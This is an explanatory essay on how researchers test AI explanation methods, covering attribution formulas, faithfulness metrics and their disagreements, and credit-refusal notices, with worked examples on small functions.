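# Meta-interpretability: how to test the methods that explain AI models

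## What explanation methods produce and why they are hard to check

An explanation method, or explainer, takes an AI model, and usually one input to it, and returns an account of the model's behaviour. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. People want such accounts because a neural network computes its output from millions of learned numbers, and almost nobody can tell from reading those numbers why the network produced that output.

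Methods that explain AI models can be wrong. Dozens exist, they often give different explanations for the same prediction, and there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with. Researchers therefore test the methods themselves. "Meta-interpretability" is an informal name for this work, which most papers classify as the evaluation of explainable AI.

### What the methods return

Explanation methods most often produce attributions, which are scores that measure how much each input feature, such as a word, a pixel or a column in a table, influences the output. Some attributions score a model's internal components instead. On an image, the scores form a heat map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares attribution to the way people assign blame, which involves imagining the outcome without the supposed cause. Many attribution methods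 therefore need a reference input, which supplies values for the features treated as absent and might be a black picture when the input is an image.

LIME arrives at similar scores by another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a complicated model may look simple close to any one input. Their procedure makes many copies of the input, removes random words or greys out random patches of the image, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Formally, it picks from a family $G$ of simple models the $g$ that minimises

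$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the model $f$ around the input $x$, $\pi_x$ fixes what counts as "around", and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The small model is a local surrogate, and its weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, which is why they ask for accuracy only in the neighbourhood.

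Other explainers look inside the model. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network, to represent a model's internal activations (the numbers its layers produce) using a small number of active features. Given an activation vector $h$, the SAE computes a list $z$, usually much longer than $h$ and mostly zeros, and reconstructs the activation as $\hat{h}=b+Dz$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many nonzero entries in $z$. This objective doesn't assign meanings to the entries, so people label them afterwards, often by looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats these labels as hypotheses. A "sentiment" feature might predict sentiment, let an engineer steer the model's tone, or contribute to the model's own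 judgement of sentiment, and each of these possibilities needs its own evidence.

Some explanations are written in ordinary language. A language model may write a rationale for its answer or, as Sun (2026) discusses in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a chain of reasoning before it answers. A newer kind of explanation comes from a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in English, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can carry enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Some evidence supports this objection. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who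 developed the approach, found that the descriptions include verifiably false statements about the model's input, at a rate that does not fall with training.

### One function, three attributions

Attribution is the easiest of these to examine on paper. Take the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_1x_2^2,$$

which Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) use in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* to compare methods. Let the input be $x=(1,2)$ and the reference input $(0,0)$. The output is $1+1\cdot 4=5$, and at the reference it is 0. How much of the 5 belongs to each feature?

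Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output in that feature's direction:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The slopes at $(1,2)$ are $1+x_2^2=5$ and $2x_1x_2=4$, so the scores are $1\cdot 5=5$ and $2\cdot 4=8$. They add up to 13, so they don't divide the output, 5, between the two inputs.

A slope at a single point can also miss things altogether. If a function climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, its slope on the flat part is zero, and the feature gets no credit for the climb. Sundararajan and colleagues' answer is integrated gradients, which average the slope along the straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

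$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

On that line the two features take the values $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$. So $x_1$ receives $1\cdot\int_0^1(1+4\alpha^2)\,d\alpha=7/3$, and $x_2$ receives $2\cdot\int_0^1 4\alpha^2\,d\alpha=8/3$. These do add up to 5. This property, called completeness, means that the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference.

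The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP, a family of attribution methods. Start with every feature at its reference value, switch features to their actual values one at a time, note how far the output moves at each step, and average over all possible orders. For $d$ features,

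$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. In the example there are two orders. If $x_1$ goes first it adds 1, and $x_2$ then adds 4. If $x_2$ goes first it adds nothing, and $x_1$ then adds 5. The averages are 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | Ranked first |
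|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 8 | 13 | $x_2$ |
| Integrated gradients | 7/3 | 8/3 | 5 | $x_2$ |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 5 | $x_1$ |

So the methods disagree about which feature matters more, even on a function this simple, and all of the disagreement comes from the product term. Each method gives $x_1$ the 1 that it contributes by itself. The other 4 needs both features, since the product is zero if either is zero, and there is no obvious way to divide it. The Shapley value splits it equally. Integrated gradients assign a third of it to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, because $x_2$ is squared. Gradient times input assigns all 4 to $x_1$ and another 8 to $x_2$.

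The arithmetic here is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar case, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a reference of zeros. Integrated gradients assign the entire output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value assigns half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues grant that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective.

The reference input matters as much as the method. If it moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, $x_1$ no longer differs from its reference value, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value both return $(0,4)$. The two methods now agree, and $x_1$, which the Shapley value had ranked first, scores zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see: what "absent" means, which reference to use, which path to follow, which altered inputs count as neighbours, and how to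 pass scores back through a network's layers. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed. The disagreements on real models are large. Krishna and colleagues, whom they cite, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

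### Faithfulness and plausibility

With a real network, where nobody can work through the algebra, it is tempting to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against this and separate two properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. (Definitions of faithfulness compete; *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for one, ties it to how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.)

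They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights misrepresent what the model used.

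An explanation that looks wrong can also point to something real. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so relying on it would help the classifier tell the classes apart. A reader who didn't know this might have blamed LIME.

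Explanations are hard to check because an odd-looking one may come from a faulty explainer or a faulty model, and a sensible-looking one may come from a faulty explainer that hides a faulty model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) lays out the four combinations of working or faulty model and working or faulty explainer. According to the paper, a person who judges by how a heat map looks draws the right conclusion in only one of the four, when both work.

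### Four levels and a missing answer

Meta-interpretability has four levels: the model, the explanation of the model, the metric (a formula that scores the explanation's quality), and the meta-evaluation, which tests whether the metric is reliable and measures what it should.

The small function shows why nobody can stop at the third level. One possible metric resets the feature that an explanation ranks first to zero and records how far the output falls. Resetting $x_1$ takes the output from 5 to 0, while resetting $x_2$ takes it from 5 to 1, so the Shapley ranking, which puts $x_1$ first, scores higher than a ranking that puts $x_2$ first. Another metric raises the top-ranked feature by 1% and records the change. Raising $x_1$ adds 0.05 to the output and raising $x_2$ adds about 0.08, so the Shapley ranking now scores lower. Both metrics are reasonable, so someone has to decide which one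 bears on the question the explanation was supposed to answer.

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) found that one faithfulness metric ranked plain gradients as the best explainer for a digit-classifying network, while another ranked them as the worst. They attribute the disagreement to a lack of labels for correct explanations. Engineers can check a model's predictions against labels, such as the digit a picture shows, but they have no equivalent for explanations. The explanations therefore go unverified, which makes any score computed from them uncertain too.

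Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot write correct explanations to use as labels, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explainer. People can record what they themselves would look at, for example by drawing a box around the object in a photograph, but a model may use something else. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, integrated gradients gave weight to the leaf around a cabbage butterfly. A metric based on boxes would count that as an error, although the leaf may well have helped the network.

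Experiments on the model are also hard to interpret. If deleting the pixels that an attribution ranks highest lowers the model's score, the ranking may be right, or the score may have fallen only because the edited image is unlike those the model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no experiment they could think of could separate errors caused by the edited data, the model and the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical requirements instead. Sun notes that every faithfulness test for language models relies on a proxy, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly.

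Researchers can plant a known answer, for instance by building a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label. But Hedström and colleagues caution that the trained model may not use that feature as intended, in which case a faithful explanation would not match the planted answer.

Freiesleben and König (2023) argue in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that parts of the field define a formal property, optimise an explainer for it, and then compare rival explainers by that same property, which turns benchmarks into "advertisement space". They propose either giving up on benchmarks or tying them to a purpose, since a stated purpose brings back some notion of a right answer. They also object to the claim that explainers can be wrong, because each explainer describes its own formal quantity. That objection is reasonable for the three attributions above, but it is less helpful to the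 judge, who wants to know about the defendant's case rather than a formal quantity.

### The tests on offer

Since no single check settles the matter, researchers have built several families of test:

- Mathematical analysis works out from an attribution's formula which questions it can answer at all.
- Second-order attribution applies one attribution method to the output of another, to find out what drives the scores.
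- Randomisation tests replace a model's learned weights with random ones and check whether the explanation changes.
- Removal tests delete or replace features and compare the model's response with the scores.
- Known-answer tests check whether an explainer recovers an explanation that the experimenters fixed beforehand.
- Tests of metrics feed a metric noise, or deliberately bad explanations, and watch the score.
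- Circularity checks look for cases where an explainer and its judge share the same errors, as two language models might.
- User studies measure whether people do a task better with the explanation than without it.

The literature behind this list is large. Dembinsky and colleagues, who last searched databases in January 2025, reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. Even with studies of human participants excluded, those papers contained more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers merged into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups are intended specifically to measure faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity.

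Research is spread unevenly across the 41 groups of tests. The largest group, which compares explanations with annotated or synthetic datasets, draws on 119 papers, and the group that removes features in the order an attribution ranks them draws on 75. Eight groups rest on a single paper each. These figures count papers that proposed a test, not papers that later used it, so a well-known test such as randomising a model's weights can have only five. The figure of 119 also overstates the work on faithfulness, because some of those datasets treat human annotations as the correct answer, and agreement with human annotators is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Only two of the groups have direct support in the literature for testing natural-language explanations.

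Few of the metrics come with a threshold, so a practitioner can learn very little from a score of 0.6 alone. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing it with the score of a naive or random explanation on the same metric. That explanation serves as a control, and an explainer that scores no better than the control has a problem, even if its score looks good.

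## Deciding what an explanation claims and what would count against it

Suppose a model rates a film review as negative and an explainer highlights the word "terrible". One reader takes the highlight to mean that the model would have been less sure without the word. Another takes it to mean that the word was enough by itself. If the review also contains "dreadful", and either word alone would make the model as sure of a negative rating as both together, only the second reader is right. Testing the highlight requires choosing one of these readings first, and people often choose without noticing when they pick a metric.

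### Three formulas and what they test

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, give a formula for each reading. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts for the input $x$, and let $R$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R),$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without the highlighted words and $x_R$ is the highlighted words alone. Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the model depended on the highlight, so a large drop counts in the highlight's favour. Sufficiency tests the claim that the highlight supports the prediction by itself, so a small drop counts in its favour. (The name is confusing, since a good highlight has low sufficiency.) The word "terrible" in the review above would score near zero on both, which is excellent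 for sufficiency and poor for comprehensiveness.

An attribution gives every word a score, so DeYoung and colleagues first turn it into a highlight by keeping only the top-scoring words. They keep as many as people highlighted on average in the same dataset. The sizes of the scores then don't matter, so halving them all would leave both results unchanged.

Infidelity does use the sizes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

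$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. The product $\phi^{\top}I$ is the drop in output that the attribution $\phi$ predicts for that change, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

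Yeh and colleagues prove that the best possible attribution depends on the distribution of $I$, the changes whose effects it must predict. If the only change is to remove all the features at once, any attribution with the completeness property gets an infidelity of zero, the best possible score. Tiny steps in one feature at a time favour the gradient. Setting single features to zero favours occlusion, which scores each feature by the drop from removing it alone. Removing random groups of features, with suitable weights on the group sizes, favours the Shapley value. Infidelity is therefore a family of tests, and an explainer's infidelity score means little unless the paper reporting it states which changes were used.

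### The small function again

The function from the previous section, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at the input $(1,2)$, shows that the ranking of features depends on how they are changed. Deleting $x_1$ lowers the output by 5 and deleting $x_2$ lowers it by 4, so $x_1$ ranks first. For a small proportional change, $x_2$ ranks first, because the output changes by 8 units per unit of proportional change in $x_2$ and by 5 for $x_1$. The description "a small change" is still too vague, because if both features change by the same small absolute amount, the slopes are 5 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, and $x_1$ ranks first again.

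The table gives the infidelity of the three earlier attributions under three kinds of change. Each score measures a feature's whole contribution relative to zero, so according to the attribution, shrinking a feature by a tenth should lower the output by a tenth of that feature's score. For example, the Shapley values of 3 and 2 predict drops of 3 and 2 when the features are set to zero one at a time. The actual drops are 5 and 4, so both errors are 2 and the mean squared error is 4.

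| Method (scores of $x_1$, $x_2$) | Remove one feature, picked at random | Remove both | Shrink one feature slightly, picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (5, 8) | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients (7/3, 8/3) | 4.4 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Shapley value (3, 2) | 4 | 0 | 20 |

(The last column divides by the square of the proportional step, since the raw errors would be tiny.)

The first and last columns rank the three methods in opposite orders. The function, the input and the scores are the same in every column, so which method ranks best depends on the test.

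No pair of scores can give a perfect result in both columns, because the first requires scores of 5 and 4, which sum to 9, and the second requires a sum of 5. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of heat maps tend to assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. The product term in this function violates that assumption, so two scores can't be used to predict the effect of every removal.

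### Rank non-equivalence

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls two metrics rank-non-equivalent if such a reversal is possible, meaning that for some model score and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. The paper uses a single small model to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are each rank-non-equivalent to the other two. The model has four on/off features, and its score is 20 when all four are on. Infidelity here switches off one feature at a time, and the other two metrics use each attribution's top two features.

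| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. Switching off feature 1 lowers the score by 12 points, and switching off the others lowers it by 3, 2 and 1, so the first attribution predicts these effects perfectly. But features 1 and 2 together produce a score of only 1 without the others, so the first attribution has the worst sufficiency of the three. The last attribution has the best comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2.

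The definition requires only one such case, so it doesn't establish how often metrics disagree in practice. DeYoung and colleagues' results give some idea. They scored LIME, gradients and attention weights (numbers inside a network that set how much it draws on each word) on seven datasets. On each dataset, the same explainer came first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and on six of them it was LIME. The metrics disagreed about the lower ranks, where gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets but lost to it on sufficiency on five. The margins were often small. On film reviews, gradients led by 0.142 to 0.129 on comprehensiveness and trailed by 0.112 to 0.097 on sufficiency.

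Explanations in ordinary language seem to fare worse. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to explanations from four language models. On ECQA, a commonsense question set, the metrics disagreed on 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected if each passed half the explanations at random. Even for the model where they agreed most, they disagreed on 36%.

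### The faithfulness functional

To find out where metrics part ways, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

Scoring an explanation $e$ of the model's output at $x$ requires a set of comparisons $\nu$, an assessment rule $\ell$ and an aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$. Each comparison $\omega$ pairs $x$ with an altered input $x'$. The assessment rule converts the model's outputs at $x$ and $x'$ into an assessment of the explanation. The aggregation rule combines these assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

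Take infidelity. A comparison is a random change $I$, and the altered input is $x'=x-I$. The assessment rule is

$$\ell(\omega)=-\big(f(x)-f(x')-\phi^{\top}(x-x')\big)^2,$$

and the aggregation rule is the mean. The result is infidelity with a minus sign in front, because the functional gives higher scores to better explanations. In the table for the small function, only $\nu$ changed from column to column, and that was enough to reverse the ranking.

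Comprehensiveness compares the model's output on the original input, $x$, with its output on a single altered input, $x'$, which has the highlighted features removed. The score is the drop in output, $f(x)-f(x')$. The explanation therefore determines which altered input is tested, whereas in infidelity it predicts how the model's output will change, and that prediction can be wrong.

Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight metrics this way, and each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Some of the eight require scores to track changes in the output. Others require the output to change when the important features change, or to stay much the same when only those features remain. The framework does not cover comparisons that depend on seeing the model's responses, or tests that retrain the model.

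### A refused loan

The functional shows which choices a tester has made, but the tester still has to defend them. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons or tell applicants that they may ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender scored, which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. But it doesn't require the lender to state how or why a factor hurt the applicant ("length of residence" is enough) or to use any particular method of choosing reasons.

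*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo for explaining why a model refused someone credit. The method compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, and uses the Shapley value to divide the gap in their predicted risk (measured in log-odds) among the features. Features that measure much the same thing are grouped together, and the groups with the largest shares are given as the reasons for the refusal. In an example on simulated data, the model refuses anyone with a default risk above 25%. One refused applicant has a risk of 29.4%, and the reference applicant has a risk of 1.6%. Credit age accounts for 59% of the gap and recent credit inquiries for 36%, so these are the two reasons given.

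Shanklin and colleagues turn this method into a metric that scores a notice. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. The assessment records how far the predicted risk falls and what fraction of the named factors was replaced, and the aggregation rule is the correlation between the two. Among notices of the same length, those that Nair and colleagues' method would produce always score highest on this metric. Two choices in the comparisons then need justification.

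The first is the reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that someone near the approval threshold suits this setting, because the notice explains why the lender refused and should help the applicant see where the application fell short. One of the CFPB's two example methods also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their illustration uses one with a risk of 1.6%, far below the cut-off of 25%.

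I'd call this support rather than proof, if only because the CFPB's other example compares the applicant with all applicants.

 

Choosing a comparison group near the threshold doesn't settle which reason for a refusal is largest either. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who is using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency is the largest reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. With the same applicant and model, revolving credit use becomes the largest reason when the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation of 27%.

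The other choice is how to treat effects that need two factors together, and the setting does not make clear which treatment is right. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. Delinquency independently adds 3, and inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

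Ranking factors by how much changing each one alone would change the outcome isn't a safe replacement. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns no blame to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open and don't examine whether the setting justifies the assessment and aggregation rules.

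### Who settles the claim

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single relation between a model and an explanation, but that its definition is incomplete. On this view, people who use different metrics agree that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour but fill in the details differently. The alternatives are that they hold rival ideas of faithfulness, or that they measure the same quantity with different errors.

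Part of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. All eight reconstructed metrics judge explanations by the model's outputs, but the framework admits only metrics that do so. It excludes any metric that tests whether an explanation matches the network's internal steps, which someone might think a faithful explanation must do. Shanklin and colleagues do restrict their conclusion to attributions and highlights. Their stronger argument is that an explanation can be accurate only relative to a definite claim, and a list of scores or words doesn't specify one.

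Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Their main example is a system in which one network selects words from a text and a second network predicts from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard the selected words as a faithful explanation by construction, because the second network receives nothing else. But the first network could make the decision itself and encode it in the selection, for example by choosing words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for another. The selected words would then pass a sufficiency test but still mislead anyone who read them.

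To test whether this worry is realistic, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, it reached 69% for one such system and 54% for another. They grant that this leaves open whether the second network uses the pattern.

They propose starting with what people will take an explanation to mean, then building a system for which that is true. In their design, the model first predicts from the full text, and a selector then looks for a highlight from which the model makes the same prediction. Readers can safely take the highlight as supporting evidence, but not as all the evidence the model used. The credit notice is a harder case for this approach because it only names a factor. An applicant may read "utilisation" as the thing to fix, while the lender means that it accounts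 for the largest share of a gap.

Freiesleben and König object to benchmarks that have neither a known answer nor a purpose, and they point out that purposes can conflict. Someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time has no use for an explanation that mentions age, because they can't make themselves younger, but someone who suspects discrimination needs that explanation.

Yeh and colleagues designed an explainer to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed from an image. On images of handwritten digits, it had an infidelity of 0.46 for such removals, against 1.20 for SHAP. They acknowledge that this result is to be expected. When they switched to the changes that suit SHAP, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. This comparison can't show which explainer is better for any particular use.

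They also tested whether explanations helped people work out what a model relied on. They trained models on pictures with an animal in one half and a caption in the other, so that each model relied on only one half, and asked 16 people to identify which. People were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity for removing a half, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three gradient-based explanations. Removing a half matched the question people had to answer, which is probably why low infidelity indicated a useful explanation here.

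The credit case suggests that Freiesleben and König are too optimistic in expecting the evaluation to follow naturally once the purpose is clear. The purpose of the notice is fairly clear, but how to treat joint effects is still open. A stated purpose rules out some tests, and the tester has to choose among the rest and acknowledge that choice.

### What to write down before testing

1. What the explanation is about: the model's score, its final decision, or the real-world outcome that the model predicts. Utilisation can add a lot to a credit score while adding little information about default, as Sudjianto and Burakov note.
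2. The claim, in one sentence, including what a high, a near-zero and a negative score mean.
3. The comparisons: which features change, whether they change together, by how much, and towards which reference input.
4. Which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number.
5. The result that would count against the explanation, with a control such as random scores. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail somewhere, so decide in advance how much error the intended use can tolerate.
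6. The reason for each of these choices, and a note of any choice that has none.

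## Deriving from the mathematics when an attribution can succeed

Once a tester has written down what an attribution claims, they may be able to work out from the method's formula, before running any experiment, whether the scores can support that claim. Every formula uses only some of the facts about a model. If two models share all of those facts, they receive the same scores, so the scores can't answer any question whose answer differs between the two models.

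### Removing features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 methods that all remove features from a model and record what happens. Three choices define each method:

- how it removes a feature, for example by setting it to zero, blurring it or averaging over replacement values;
- which behaviour it measures, such as the output for one input or the error over a whole dataset;
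- how it summarises the results, for example by removing features one at a time or by computing Shapley values.

A permutation test, for instance, removes one feature at a time, as occlusion does, but it replaces the feature with values from other inputs and records the rise in error over a dataset. The three choices are independent, so Covert and colleagues could recombine them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

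The function from the earlier sections, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at the input $(1,2)$, shows how little information such a method may use. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the method uses only four outputs: 0 with both features removed, 1 with only $x_1$, 0 with only $x_2$, and 5 with both. Different ways of summarizing these four numbers give different scores.

| Summary | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
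|---|---|---|
| Drop when the feature is removed | 5 | 4 |
| Rise when only that feature is present | 1 | 0 |
| Average output when the feature is present | 3 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 |

Now take a second function,

$$h(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1+6x_2-2x_2^2).$$

$h$ gives the same four outputs as $f$, so every row of the table stays the same. But if $x_2$ rises from 2 to 2.1, $f$ rises from 5 to 5.41 while $h$ falls from 5 to 4.78. A user therefore can't tell from any of these scores whether raising $x_2$ a little would raise or lower the output.

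Covert and colleagues argue that a method should average the model's outputs over the values that the removed features tend to take, given the features that remain, because only this choice is consistent with the rules of probability. This changes which outputs go into the calculation, but the method must still summarize the whole model with a few averages.

### Fitting a simpler model

LIME explains a model by fitting a simpler one around the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that seven other methods do this too, including some whose inventors had different aims. Each method chooses

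$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\,\ell(f,g,x,\xi),$$

where $g$ is a linear model, $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input $x$, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution that defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the mismatch.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise, shrinking towards zero | Slopes |
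| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | Random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | Random noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | The line from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The end of that line, at the input | Slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Features switched on and off | Outputs |

(KernelSHAP computes Shapley values by regression.)

Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple type can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in another. This is because the explanation is itself a simple model, so its error must be at least $d$ at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

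For the small function, the gradient at $(1,2)$ gives the linear model $5+5(x_1-1)+4(x_2-2)$. It predicts 5.4 at $(1,2.1)$, where the true output is 5.41, but $-8$ at $(0,0)$, where the true output is 0.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it only guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, possibly one that nobody cares about. If the model is linear, then $d=0$ and the theorem rules out nothing. But the choice of neighbourhood matters in practice. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then changed the features that each method ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, these changes should leave the prediction almost the same. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when a little random noise was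 added.

Han and colleagues also propose a minimum requirement that if the model is linear, the explainer should return it. With continuous inputs, gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights $w_i$, while the other five return $w_ix_i$. The second answer measures a feature's contribution relative to zero, so I would not call it wrong. But it gives a feature whose value is zero a score of zero, however heavily the model weights it.

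More seriously, on/off methods can give a score of zero to a feature that the output is sensitive to. For example, $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, so switching the feature off when $x=1$ doesn't change the output and the feature scores zero, even though the slope at $x=1$ is $-\pi$.

### Dividing up interactions

The attributions of the small function disagreed because of its product term. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) generalize this observation in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They expand the model around the reference input as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the features. A term with one feature is an independent effect, and a term with several is an interaction effect. They prove that each of the fourteen methods adds up these effects with its own weights.

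The small function is already such a sum. At $(1,2)$, the term $x_1$ has an independent effect of 1, and $x_1x_2^2$ has an interaction effect of 4. The first section's splits of that 4 follow general rules. The Shapley value divides any interaction equally among its features, and integrated gradients divide it in proportion to their powers. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to every feature involved, so it scores $x_1$ at $1+4=5$ and $x_2$ at $4$.

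Gradient times input fits less well. Deng and colleagues describe it as keeping only first-order effects, which are 1 and 0 around zero. But the actual scores are 5 and 8, because the method takes the gradient at the input rather than at the reference. Here it multiplies each effect by the feature's power, which gives $1+4\cdot1=5$ and $4\cdot2=8$.

Deng and colleagues checked their formulas by comparing predicted and actual scores for seven of the methods on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The average errors were below 3%. But they placed the reference very close to the input and kept only terms up to second order, so the check covers an easy case, and using a black image as the reference would be harder.

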